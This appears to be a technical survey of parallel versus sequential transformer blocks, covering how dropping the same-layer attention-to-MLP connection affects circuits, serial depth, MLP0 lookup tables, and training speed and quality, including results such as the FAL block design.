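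Early MLPs lose a much larger share of their head inputs than late ones, which the average doesn't show. Every parallel MLP lacks the H incoming edges from the heads in its own layer, but a late MLP can still read from many heads in earlier layers. The MLP in layer ℓ loses 1/(ℓ + 1) of its head inputs, which is all of them in layer 0, half in layer 1 and 8% in layer 11. This fraction doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the first MLP loses all of its head inputs in both PaLM and Pythia 70M.

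Other ways of counting edges give different totals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 possible edges in GPT-2 Small, which equals 12 × 13 × 66, the number of edges into heads from the heads and MLPs of earlier layers, with one edge per pair. By that count, a parallel model of the same shape loses no edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of the graph, which brings the average for one set of IOI prompts to about 593,000 edges. By that count, the parallel design would lack 144 edges per position.

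The total number of missing edges can't tell us how many a model would have used, because circuits contain few of the available edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists 262 edges in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete a date range with a later year. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) searched for circuits on the same task many times with different settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. Losing 144 edges could leave such a circuit intact or remove much of it.

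*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that 62% of circuit edges in Pythia's 70M model and 89% in its 410M model skip at least one layer. Much of this follows from the number of layers, since 67% of the pairs of different layers in the six-layer 70M model are at least two apart, as are 92% in the 24-layer 410M model. Because Pythia has no same-layer connections, these circuits can't show how often a sequential model would use such connections.

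### Serial depth

Serial depth is the largest number of sublayers that can act one after another along a single route. A sequential model with L layers has a serial depth of 2L, because a route can go through both sublayers of every layer. A parallel model has a serial depth of L, so the depth of the 12-layer model falls from 24 to 12.

The average path shortens less than the longest one. A path drawn at random from the sequential expansion includes each of the 2L sublayers with probability 1/2, so its mean length is L. In the parallel expansion, two of the three ways through a layer include a sublayer, so the mean length is 2L/3. With 12 layers, the mean falls from 12 sublayers to 8.

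The halving also depends on counting attention and the MLP as one step each. If attention takes s elementary operations in sequence and the MLP takes t, a sequential layer takes s + t and a parallel layer takes the larger of s and t. The parallel layer has half the depth only if s and t are equal.

Both figures apply to a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that writes out intermediate results can build on them in later passes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) therefore measures depth only between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. On this view, the parallel block limits how much a model can do between written tokens, but not how many tokens it can write.

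For circuits, it is more useful to ask how many layers a given chain of operations needs.

| Chain | Sequential layers | Parallel layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, attention | 2 | 2 |
| Attention, MLP | 1 | 2 |
| Attention, MLP, attention | 2 | 3 |
| k alternations of attention and MLP | k | 2k |

A parallel model needs one layer for every sublayer in the chain. A sequential model needs one fewer layer for each MLP that directly follows attention. Chains without such a step, including the two-head induction circuit, need the same number of layers in both designs. If the alternation starts with an MLP, the sequential model needs k + 1 layers, because it can't run an MLP and then attention within one layer.

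Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found examples of these chains in a small sequential model. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. They traced the circuits by ablating one edge at a time.

Early in training, the model predicts from how often each state has occurred. Attention in layer 0 averages over the sequence, and MLP0 turns that average into a prediction. This takes one layer if attention and the MLP run in sequence, or two if they run in parallel.

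When the training set contains many Markov chains, the model learns an induction circuit. The queries, keys and values of its second attention module come mostly through MLP0. This path runs through attention, then an MLP, then attention again, so a parallel model would need a third layer to reproduce it. But Gibson and colleagues note that an induction head doesn't require the MLP, and without it two parallel layers are enough.

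When there are few Markov chains, the model instead learns to recognize which one produced the sequence and recall the transition probabilities it memorized for that chain. This circuit uses both attention modules and both MLPs, which is why, according to Gibson and colleagues, the full range of behaviour requires at least two layers. A parallel model would need four layers to apply the same four sublayers in sequence. They didn't train any parallel models, however, and a shallower one might solve the task in a different way.

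### Copying one design with the other

Extra layers can fully make up for the missing connection, although the minimum-layer table doesn't show this. A parallel model with 2L layers can copy any sequential model with L layers by using two of its layers for each layer of the original.

The first of the two parallel layers uses the original attention weights, and its MLP's output weights and bias are set to zero, so it turns x into y = x + a(x). The second uses the original MLP weights, and its attention output is zeroed in the same way, so it turns y into y + m(y), which is exactly the output of the sequential layer.

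This copy would also work with layer normalization, which is left out here, because each parallel layer normalizes its own input just as each sequential sublayer does. But the copy needs twice as many layers, so copying a 12-layer model takes 24 attention modules and 24 MLPs, half of which always output zero. Running twice as many layers in sequence also removes the speed advantage that motivated the parallel design.

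Conversely, a sequential model can copy a parallel one without extra layers, but it needs a wider residual stream. Attention has to write to empty coordinates that the MLP of the same layer ignores. From the next layer on, every sublayer reads the sum of the original and new coordinates. Each MLP then receives x, as in the parallel model, instead of x + a(x).

The simplest version gives every layer its own set of coordinates. If all heads together can write in as many directions as the stream has, a 12-layer model needs 13 times the original width. For Pythia 160M, that means 9,984 numbers per token instead of 768.

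The stream can be narrower if layers reuse the coordinates. The MLP in the next layer can move the stored attention output into the main coordinates and clear the space, while that layer's attention module writes to a second set. Two spare sets are enough, so the stream needs only three times its original width, or 2,304 numbers. The move takes two extra neurons per coordinate, because both ReLU and GELU satisfy g(v) − g(−v) = v. That adds 1,536 neurons to the 3,072 in each MLP.

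This copy does depend on ignoring layer normalization, through which the fresh coordinates would still affect the MLP.

A trained sequential model of ordinary width has little room in its residual stream for this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues point out that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding MLPs together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. One head can still easily write where a particular MLP doesn't read, and a few heads could too, which may be all that a particular circuit requires.

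### How much depth trained models use

A model's architecture determines its serial depth. Effective depth is the measured amount of that depth the model uses after training. If sequential models leave much of their serial depth unused, a parallel model might lose little by having less of it.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the size of each layer's output relative to the stream and found that it dropped sharply around the middle of the network. They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none at later token positions. These layers still mattered for predicting the current token, so Csordás and colleagues concluded that they mostly refine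 the prediction rather than compute results for other layers to build on.

The layers that mattered were about the same at every difficulty level, both on graded mathematics problems and on questions that require several facts in succession. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps between the layers of two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

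*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these measurements to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The ratio of effective to total depth stayed roughly constant across sizes, and training for long written reasoning didn't raise it. But the ratio depends heavily on how effective depth is defined. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, it is 73% if effective depth is the point where layers switch from erasing features in the stream to strengthening them, and 95% if it is the point where the top five tokens decoded from the stream after each layer begin to resemble the final ones.

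Such figures don't show that halving serial depth is harmless. In Llama, the layers that build little on one another are in the second half of the network, but the parallel design removes a step from every layer, including the early ones that do build on one another. The experiments that skip whole layers also can't isolate the effect of the step from attention to the MLP within a layer.

All the models in these two studies are sequential, but later work has measured parallel ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tested Pythia 6.9B alongside GPT2-XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using a trained probe to read a prediction from the stream after each layer. In Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third in the last layer. Almost 80% of those early predictions later changed. The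 sequential models showed the same progression from common tokens to ones that fit the context.

They also copied Pythia's internal state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. After a copy in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. After a copy in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The other models behaved similarly, so the parallel block doesn't prevent this two-stage use of depth.

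In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues tested four Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and several other model families on short stories about relatives. The models had to combine two to ten family relations to work out another. In both Pythia and GPT-2, as in Llama, later layers contributed less to the residual stream.

Curth and colleagues' results on difficulty partly contradict the earlier studies. Some of the larger models, though none from the Pythia or GPT-2 families, reached plausible answers several layers earlier for easy questions than for hard ones. After training on the task, both Pythia and GPT-2 models used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relations was longer. The researchers describe the models they tested as architecturally similar and don't analyze the block design.

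Gahtan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 16 models, five of them Pythia. They use "effective depth" to mean the number of distinguishable states the stream passes through, which is different from its meaning in the studies above. To calculate it, they measured how similar the stream is at each pair of layers, averaged over the tokens of 10,000 passages, and combined the similarities into a number between 1 and L.

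Even if every layer added something completely new, this number would be only 2L/(L + 1), because each state still contains everything added before. For Pythia 160M, this formula gives 1.85, but the measured value is 1.34, 27% lower. The table gives this shortfall for several models, with and without rescaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging.

| Model | Block | Shortfall | Shortfall after rescaling |
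|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | parallel | 27% | 34% |
| Pythia 1.4B | parallel | 26% | 42% |
| OLMo 2 1B | sequential | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | sequential | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | sequential | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | sequential | 44% | 43% |

Without rescaling, Pythia appears to pass through more distinct states than OLMo 2, but so do Llama and Mistral, which are sequential. After rescaling, Pythia 1.4B is close to all four sequential models. Gahtan and colleagues don't attribute the differences between families to any single design choice, and they warn that a low value doesn't mean layers go unused.

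None of these studies compares two models that differ only in their block design. The three that include Pythia also measure the residual stream only after complete layers, so they can't detect whether an MLP uses the attention output from the same layer.

A model can also score low on measured depth use and still need a strict minimum number of layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of various depths on synthetic data and compared them with an algorithm that solves the task in seven steps. The deeper transformers spread the same computation over all their layers, which would look like unused depth on most of the measures above. But predictions got worse below a certain number of layers.

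## What the first MLP can see

In a parallel model, MLP0 is the only MLP that receives no input from attention heads. Its output therefore depends only on the token embedding at its own position and anything the model adds to that embedding before layer 0.

GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding, so every sublayer that reads the stream also receives the position. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, PaLM and Pythia use rotary positions instead. Each head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that grows with the position, so the match between a query and a key depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The rotation happens inside the attention module and leaves the embedding in the stream unchanged.

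### One vector per vocabulary item

With E(t) for the embedding of token t, the output of MLP0 in a parallel model with rotary positions is

MLP0(t) = m(LN(E(t)))

MLP0's output depends only on the current token, not on the surrounding text. The token "bank" gets the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank loan", and at every position. MLP0 is therefore a fixed table with one vector per vocabulary item, and anyone with the weights can compute it without running the model on any text.

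*Transformer tricks* (Graef, 2024) uses this to speed up inference. For each token in the vocabulary, the method precomputes the layer 0 query, key and value vectors, along with the sum of the embedding and the MLP0 output. In Pythia 6.9B, it stores 16,384 numbers per token, and the resulting table replaces 184.5 million weights. The model then looks up one row per token, but its total memory grows by 6% because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Inference speeds up by at most about 3%, since the trick applies to only one of 32 layers.

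In sequential models with rotary positions, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, Graef can precompute the queries, keys and values but not the MLP, because its input also includes the output of layer 0 attention. In GPT-2's design, even the queries, keys and values can't be precomputed this way, because of the added position vectors.

The table is more useful for interpretability than for speed. Researchers usually study a neuron by searching a large body of text for passages that activate it, and they can miss rare ones. For an MLP0 neuron in Pythia, a list of its activations on every token in the vocabulary completely describes when it fires. The table doesn't cover the whole residual stream after layer 0, because the attention heads in layer 0 also write to the stream. Layer 1 reads E(t) + MLP0(t), which is the same wherever the token occurs, plus an attention output that varies with the text.

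*MemoryLLM* (2026) extends the idea to every layer by giving each MLP only the token embedding, which makes them all lookup tables. Removing one of these MLPs does much less damage if it comes after the first few layers, whereas in an ordinary model the damage is greatest near both ends of the network. Context-free MLPs thus seem to contribute most in the early layers, and Pythia's only context-free MLP is its first.

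### MLP0's output as the token's working representation

Many circuit analyses involve working out what a head does when it attends to a particular token. The original method, from Elhage and colleagues, feeds the token's embedding directly into the head's weights. Later work often uses the output of the first MLP (MLP0) instead, treating that MLP as an extension of the embedding.

This practice grew out of work on GPT-2 Small. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) call the output of MLP0, computed with attention ablated, the "effective embedding". They note that GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and that earlier circuit studies often found MLP0's output more important than the embedding. When they subtracted the embedding from the stream just after MLP0 added its output, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.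 The rest of the network therefore hardly needs the original embedding.

The effective embedding of GPT-2 is an approximation, because MLP0 normally also receives positional information and the output of the layer 0 heads. McDougall and colleagues measured the error for head 7 in layer 10, which lowers the probability of repeated words that earlier layers wrongly predict. For the tokens the head attended to most, in the passages where it helped most, they kept only the component of its key input along the token's effective embedding. The head's attention to these tokens averaged 0.21, and the median change was a drop of 0.09. The approximation therefore misses much of what this head uses.

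They then tried a longer approximation, in which they let each token attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker. They used the stream just before layer 10 in place of the effective embedding. The median fall shrank to 0.06. The remaining fall shows that context from other tokens affects the head.

The same test would probably show a loss in Pythia too. MLP0's output is exact there, but a head in layer 10 also reads what layers 1 to 9 have written. Pythia also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so its later heads might read the original embedding, which later heads in GPT-2 Small ignore. If they do read it, one can use E(t) + MLP0(t), which is just as exact.

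### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used this method across several model families. A successor head is an attention head that moves an item in an ordered sequence one step forward, from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "first" to "second". To find such heads, they computed what they call the effective OV (output-value) circuit for every head:

logits = U · W_OV · MLP0(E(t))

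W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices, and U is again the unembedding. The result is what the head would add to the logits if it attended only to that token.

Gould and colleagues applied the formula to eight kinds of sequence, including the numbers 1 to 200, number words, days, months and letters. A head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Its successor score is the share of all tokens on which it succeeds, and a head with a score above one half counts as a successor head.

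"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" reports successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Not every model had them, and GPT-2 Large had none above the cutoff. They are rare within a model. In Pythia 1.4B, head 0 in layer 12 scores eight times as high as the next best head.

The formula's MLP0 step is exact for only one of the three families.

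| Family | Position in MLP0's input | Layer 0 attention in MLP0's input | MLP0(E(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | no | no | exact |
| Llama 2 | no | yes | approximate |
| GPT-2 | yes | yes | approximate |

The approximation is good enough to find clear successor heads in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but it makes negative results less certain. GPT-2 Large may have no such head, or it may have one that depends on something the formula leaves out. Even in Pythia, where the first step is exact, the whole calculation is still approximate because the formula omits everything added by layers between MLP0 and the head.

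Gould and colleagues also tested the head in Pythia 1.4B on 64 passages of real text containing numbered lists. In all of them, it contributed more than any other head to the logit of the correct next number. MLP0 can't predict successors without it. When they decoded predictions from the residual stream straight after MLP0, fewer than 1% were successors, and most were common continuations, such as "time" after "first".

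MLP0 prepares the numbers for the head. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits vectors into a few reusable features, and found features in MLP0's output that encode a number's last digit. A classifier trained only on numerals to predict this digit also worked on 94 of 102 other tokens, including month names and Roman numerals. Pythia's MLP0 is a lookup table over tokens, so "February" has the same "2" feature in every text. The features also appeared in a GPT-2 Medium model, so they do not depend on the parallel block.

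### Addition in a single layer

The limits on MLP0 are most severe in a one-layer model, where no later MLP can make up for them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a sequential one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The model has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input has the form "a b =", and it predicts the answer at the equals sign.

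The trained model places each number on a circle, representing a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for certain frequencies w. To add two angles, it uses the standard identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

and then gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos w(a + b − c), which is largest for the correct c. The model uses five frequencies.

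The identities require multiplying a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention brings both numbers to the equals sign, where the MLP approximately multiplies them. Two of the four heads also compute products, each for one frequency, while the other two mainly strengthen the signal. When Nanda and colleagues cut the skip connection around the MLP, accuracy did not change. The trained model therefore relies almost entirely on the path from attention through the same layer's MLP to the logits, and a parallel block removes that path.

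No published study appears to have trained a parallel version of this model, so what follows is a derivation. Write x₌ for the embedding of the equals sign plus its position vector. These are the same in every problem, and the logits of the parallel version are

logits = U · x₌ + U · m(x₌) + U · attention(a, b)

The MLP at the equals sign receives only x₌, so it adds the same vector to the residual stream whether the problem is 100 + 20 or 1 + 1. The MLPs at the positions of a and b receive those numbers, but no later layer can move their results to the equals sign. Only attention can therefore make the output there depend on a and b.

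With fixed attention weights it would fail, because each answer's logit would be the sum of one part that depends on a and one that depends on b. The correct answer's logit, averaged over all 113 × 113 problems, would then equal the average of all logits, since for any given a the correct answer takes every value from 0 to 112 as b varies, and the same holds with a and b exchanged. The same argument applies to the answer that is one too high. The two averages are therefore equal, so the correct answer cannot always have the larger logit.

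Real attention weights depend on both numbers, which offers a way out. Nanda and colleagues found that the equals sign pays almost no attention to itself, and that a head's weight on a is close to ½ + k · (s(a) − s(b)), where s is a wave and k a constant. The rest of the weight goes to b. If v(a) and v(b) are what the head copies from each number, its output is

½(v(a) + v(b)) + k · (s(a) − s(b)) · (v(a) − v(b))

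The last term contains products of a and b. With a cosine for s and a sine for v, it is proportional to

(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) = ½ sin 2wa + ½ sin 2wb − sin w(a + b)

This includes the sine of the sum. The unwanted terms depend on a alone or b alone, so another head that attends equally to both numbers can cancel them. The cosine of the sum comes from a similar combination:

(cos wa − cos wb)² − (sin wa − sin wb)² = cos 2wa + cos 2wb − 2 cos w(a + b)

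Three heads are thus enough in principle, one with cosine weights, one with sine weights and one with equal weights. A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one (1 against 0.998 before scaling), so a practical model would work better with more frequencies, which require more heads. Whether training would find this solution is unknown, although two heads in the sequential model already compute products of the right kind.

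A parallel one-layer model can also implement fewer algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes two ways in which small networks learn this task. The "Clock" algorithm uses attention to multiply, as above. In the "Pizza" algorithm, attention only adds the two embeddings, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes as an entirely linear step. The MLP then takes this sum as input and computes something close to an absolute value, so the Pizza algorithm can't run in one parallel layer.

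With a second layer, MLP1 can read what the heads of layer 0 brought to the equals sign, and both algorithms become possible again. But the same difficulty returns if fetching the numbers takes two attention layers. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer sequential model, with no MLP in layer 0, that looks up the values of variables from earlier in the prompt and adds them. An induction-like mechanism spanning both attention layers fetches the values, and the MLP in layer 1 adds them. In a parallel model, MLP1 would not receive the output of layer 1's attention, so the same circuit would need a third layer.

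### Words split into several tokens

Language models often have to combine neighbouring tokens, because many names and compound words take up two or more. Even "Harvard" splits into "Har" and "vard" when no space precedes it. In a parallel model, the earliest MLP that can recognize such a word is in layer 1, as with "Michael Jordan". Longer words don't need more layers, since several heads in layer 0 can each fetch a different token.

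Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons in Pythia that recognize two-word compounds. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They trained classifiers that used only one or a few neurons to tell each compound from pairs that share only one of its words.

Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but in a larger body of text they also fired for many unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70M model responds to "factors" in "prime factors" but also to part of "International Coven". The model can still identify a phrase by combining several such neurons. Adding the activations of three neurons from one layer separated "social security" from nearly everything else in the sample.

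Gurnee and colleagues give examples for all 21 compounds from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. They left layer 0 out of this analysis because parallel attention makes its MLP a function of the current token alone. Their results therefore fit the prediction but don't test it. They do show that Pythia starts recognizing compounds in layer 1, the first layer where its MLPs can do so, in both a six-layer model and a 16-layer one.

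They also checked the weights for signs of this shared use of neurons. A neuron that responds to many rare phrases should have large input weights and a large negative bias, so that it stays off unless several inputs activate it together. They found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. If it also occurs in layer 0 of Pythia, phrases can't explain it there, because each neuron in that layer receives only one token at a time.

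The same study found neurons that respond to the type of text, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" only in Go code. Pythia's MLP0 has no access to that context, unlike GPT-2 Small's first layer, which has context-sensitive neurons.

All seven models in the study are Pythia models. Gurnee and colleagues think it unlikely that their findings are specific to Pythia but don't rule it out. The study has no matched sequential model, so it can't show whether compound-word neurons would appear in layer 0 instead if the architecture allowed it. Pythia models don't always do such processing in the earliest layer possible, either, since MLP1 contributes little to recalling athletes' sports in the 2.8B model.

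## What the same-layer connection is worth in training and in ablation

Removing the same-layer connection delays some computations by a layer and rules out others in the last layer. Developers accepted this because sending data between chips takes up much of a large model's running time, and the parallel block halves the number of transfers.

### Why the connection is expensive

The weights of a large model don't fit on one chip, so engineers use tensor parallelism, which gives each chip a slice of every weight matrix. With two chips, each might hold half of a layer's heads and half of its MLP neurons. The name doesn't refer to parallel blocks, and sequential models use tensor parallelism too.

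Both chips start with a complete copy of the stream x. Each computes the output of its own heads, and the full attention output a(x) is the sum of the two results. The chips compute this sum with an all-reduce, which adds the partial results from every chip and sends the total back to all of them.

A sequential MLP can't start until an all-reduce has summed the attention heads' outputs across the chips. Its neurons are nonlinear, so the chips can't process their parts separately and add the results later. Suppose the heads on the first chip contribute 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and those on the second contribute −2. The correct activation is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but applying ReLU to each part and then adding gives 3 + 0 = 3. The MLP's output is also spread over the chips, so the layer needs a second all-reduce before the next layer can begin.

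In a parallel block, the MLP needs only x, which every chip already has. Each chip adds its share of the attention output to its share of the MLP output, and one all-reduce produces a(x) + m(x). For PaLM 540B, which has 118 layers, this cuts the all-reduces in a forward pass from 236 to 118. Training saves another 118 in the backward pass.

How much time parallel blocks save depends on the hardware. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found in *Ladder-Residual* that communication between GPUs can take up 38% of the generation time of a sequential model with 70 billion parameters on eight GPUs, even with fast links. Parallel blocks raised tokens per second by 22% with fast links and by 40% with slower ones. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, a sequential version of PaLM 540B took 14% longer per generated token than the parallel one on 64 chips.

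The parallel block also needs only one layer normalization, and it lets chips merge several matrix multiplications into larger, more efficient ones. The two sublayers can run at the same time because neither needs the other's output. A single GPU has no all-reduces to avoid, but it can still benefit from these other savings. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (He and Hofmann, 2023) reports a speedup of just 5% on a single GPU.

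### What developers reported about quality

For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues cite a test in Mesh Transformer JAX, the code base behind GPT-J, and report no test of their own. In the cited test, parallel blocks increased training throughput by 15% over sequential blocks. The loss curves were comparable, but the test covered only the early stages of training.

PaLM's developers found that training was about 15% faster with the parallel block. They saw a small loss of quality at 8 billion parameters and none at 62 billion, and extrapolated that the 540-billion-parameter model would lose none either. Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), partly credits the parallel block for the model's training efficiency of 57.8% of the hardware's theoretical maximum, a record for models of that size.

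Falcon, a family of open models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, also uses parallel attention and MLP blocks. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports no measurable loss in perplexity or zero-shot performance from this design.

Biderman and colleagues expected the parallel block to hurt the smaller Pythia models, but models of all sizes performed on par with OPT models with the same number of parameters and training tokens. The team says this contradicts earlier work, and that both the GPT-NeoX and PaLM papers report worse performance below six billion parameters.

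The GPT-NeoX and PaLM papers' descriptions of parallel layers don't support a cutoff at 6 billion parameters. The GPT-NeoX paper mentions only faster training and comparable early loss curves. The PaLM paper does report lower quality at a smaller scale, but that was at 8 billion parameters, above the supposed cutoff. Avoiding parallel blocks in small models may still have been good advice.

The comparison with OPT can't settle the matter either, because Pythia and OPT also differ in training data, position encoding and batch size. A gain from another difference could hide a loss from the parallel block.

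### Cutting the connection in trained models

Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, asked whether an MLP needs the latest attention output, given that the residual stream already contains the output of all earlier heads. They first compared activations in consecutive layers of GPT-2 using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure. CKA is 1 if two sets of activations have the same geometry, so that inputs close together in one are close together in the other.

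The attention outputs varied a lot from layer to layer, but the MLP inputs hardly changed. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern, with an average similarity of 0.60 for attention outputs and 0.98 for MLP inputs. Kim and colleagues concluded that a single attention output has a limited effect on the MLP's input.

They then tested this by cutting every same-layer connection in trained models. Each MLP read its layer's input without the new attention output, which was still added to the residual stream for later layers. This turns a sequential model into a parallel one with the same weights. For comparison, they also removed the attention modules altogether.

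The table gives the resulting perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 892 has the same average loss as one that guesses uniformly among 892 tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | Connections cut | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.39 | 892 | 5,340 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 25.12 | 505 | 3,996 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 1.80 | 37 | 1,485 |

Llama 2 7B, CodeLlama and the vision model rely heavily on their same-layer connections. Cutting these connections increases the loss 73% as much as removing all attention does in Llama 2 7B, 59% as much in the vision model and 45% as much in CodeLlama. Kim and colleagues emphasize that cutting the connections does far less damage than removing attention, and in Llama 2 7B it increases perplexity only 17% as much. The difference is much smaller when measured by loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity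 and the quantity that training minimizes.

The result also shows that similar inputs don't guarantee similar outputs. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP inputs of neighbouring layers are almost identical by CKA, yet the model fails when its MLPs lose the latest attention output. Sonkar and Baraniuk's argument from the short attention outputs of RoBERTa-large has the same weakness, because even a short vector can switch a neuron on. Small changes can also accumulate over many layers.

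Removing the attention output from the MLPs' input may exaggerate how much the MLPs depend on information from the text. Part of that output may be the same for every token, and an MLP trained with this constant part will work badly without it, even if it conveys nothing about the context. Replacing the output with its average would separate the effect of losing the constant part from that of losing information about the context. Kim and colleagues also cut all the connections at once, so their results don't show how much any single layer contributes.

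### Training both designs from scratch

A fairer test of the parallel design is to train parallel and sequential versions of a model from scratch under the same conditions. Three studies have done this and published scores for both.

| Study | Model size | Training | Measure | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Hofmann | 120M | 24 hours on one GPU | GLUE score | 78.9 | 78.5 |
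| Kim and colleagues | 774M | 4 billion tokens | perplexity | 17.75 | 17.80 |
| | | | SuperGLUE score | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.2B | 100 billion tokens | perplexity | 18.54 | 18.95 |
| | | | accuracy, six tasks | 59.98 | 58.75 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.5B | 100 billion tokens | perplexity | 14.48 | 14.96 |
| | | | accuracy, six tasks | 64.11 | 63.03 |

Lower perplexity is better, and for the other measures higher is better. The sequential model wins every comparison, but usually by very little.

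He and Hofmann trained BERT-style models, which fill in missing words, and tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Of the three studies, only theirs reports variation between runs. Across three random seeds, the scores varied by 0.6 to 0.7 points, more than the difference between the designs. Both models trained for the same length of time, so the faster parallel model completed about 5% more steps.

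Kim and colleagues trained models with the 36-layer architecture of GPT-2 Large. On four GPUs with slow links, training took 13.2 days for the sequential version and 8.6 days for the parallel one. Perplexity differed by 0.3%, but the parallel version scored 2.6 points lower on average on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

Two of the eight SuperGLUE tasks account for most of that drop. In one, the model must decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. The sequential model got 45.2% right and the parallel model 36.5%, but random guessing would get about half right, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in ability. In the other, the model must fill in a missing name after reading a news article, and the sequential model scored 57.4 and the parallel model 48.6. The parallel model did better on two other tasks.

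Kim and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of these differences. Another of their models used parallel blocks everywhere except in layer 0, which kept its same-layer connection. Its perplexity was 17.98, compared with 17.80 for the fully parallel model, even though the extra connection should not do any harm. If chance caused that difference of 0.18, it could also explain the gap of 0.05 between the sequential and parallel models.

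Zhang and colleagues found larger gaps, with perplexity 2.2% higher for the parallel model at 1.2 billion parameters and 3.3% higher at 3.5 billion. They also trained for much longer, using about 83 and 29 tokens per parameter respectively, compared with about five in Kim and colleagues' runs. The sequential design's advantage may appear only after more training, in which case the early loss curves that Black and colleagues cite would not show it either. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

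The perplexity gap in Zhang and colleagues' results also grows with model size, whereas the loss of quality in the PaLM comparison disappeared as models grew. The findings are compatible, since the PaLM comparison began at 8 billion parameters, but together they don't support a rule that larger models lose less quality.

### Which attention output the MLPs need

After finding that cutting the connection hurts trained models, Kim and colleagues looked for a signal that could replace it. They measured how strongly the loss responds to small changes in each attention output. In Llama 2 7B, the loss responded 5.9 times as strongly to changes in the first layer as it did, on average, to changes in later layers. In CodeLlama 34B, removing attention from the first layer raised perplexity from 1.80 to 4.56, while removing attention from a single later layer raised perplexity to only 1.81 on average.

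They therefore designed a block called FAL, for "First Attentions Last", which sends the attention output of layer 0 to the MLP in every layer. A second version, FAL+, does this without removing the same-layer connections. For layer ℓ, with xₗ for the stream entering it, aₗ for its attention output and LN for layer normalization, the MLP reads

sequential: LN(xₗ + aₗ)

parallel: LN(xₗ)

FAL: LN(xₗ) + LN(a₀)

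FAL+: LN(xₗ + aₗ) + LN(a₀)

The chips need to share a₀ only once, so FAL trains as fast as the parallel block. They also tried a version of FAL in which each MLP reads the normalized attention output of its own layer instead of a₀. At 774 million parameters, the perplexities were

| Design | Perplexity | Training days |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 17.75 | 13.2 |
| Parallel | 17.80 | 8.6 |
| Parallel except in layer 0 | 17.98 | 8.6 |
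| FAL | 17.55 | 8.6 |
| FAL with aₗ instead of a₀ | 21.34 | 13.2 |
| FAL+ | 17.24 | 13.2 |

FAL does better than the sequential model even though it has the same-layer connection only in layer 0. It also recovers the lost SuperGLUE points, averaging 48.5. At 1.5 billion parameters, its perplexity is 14.23, against 14.72 for the sequential model.

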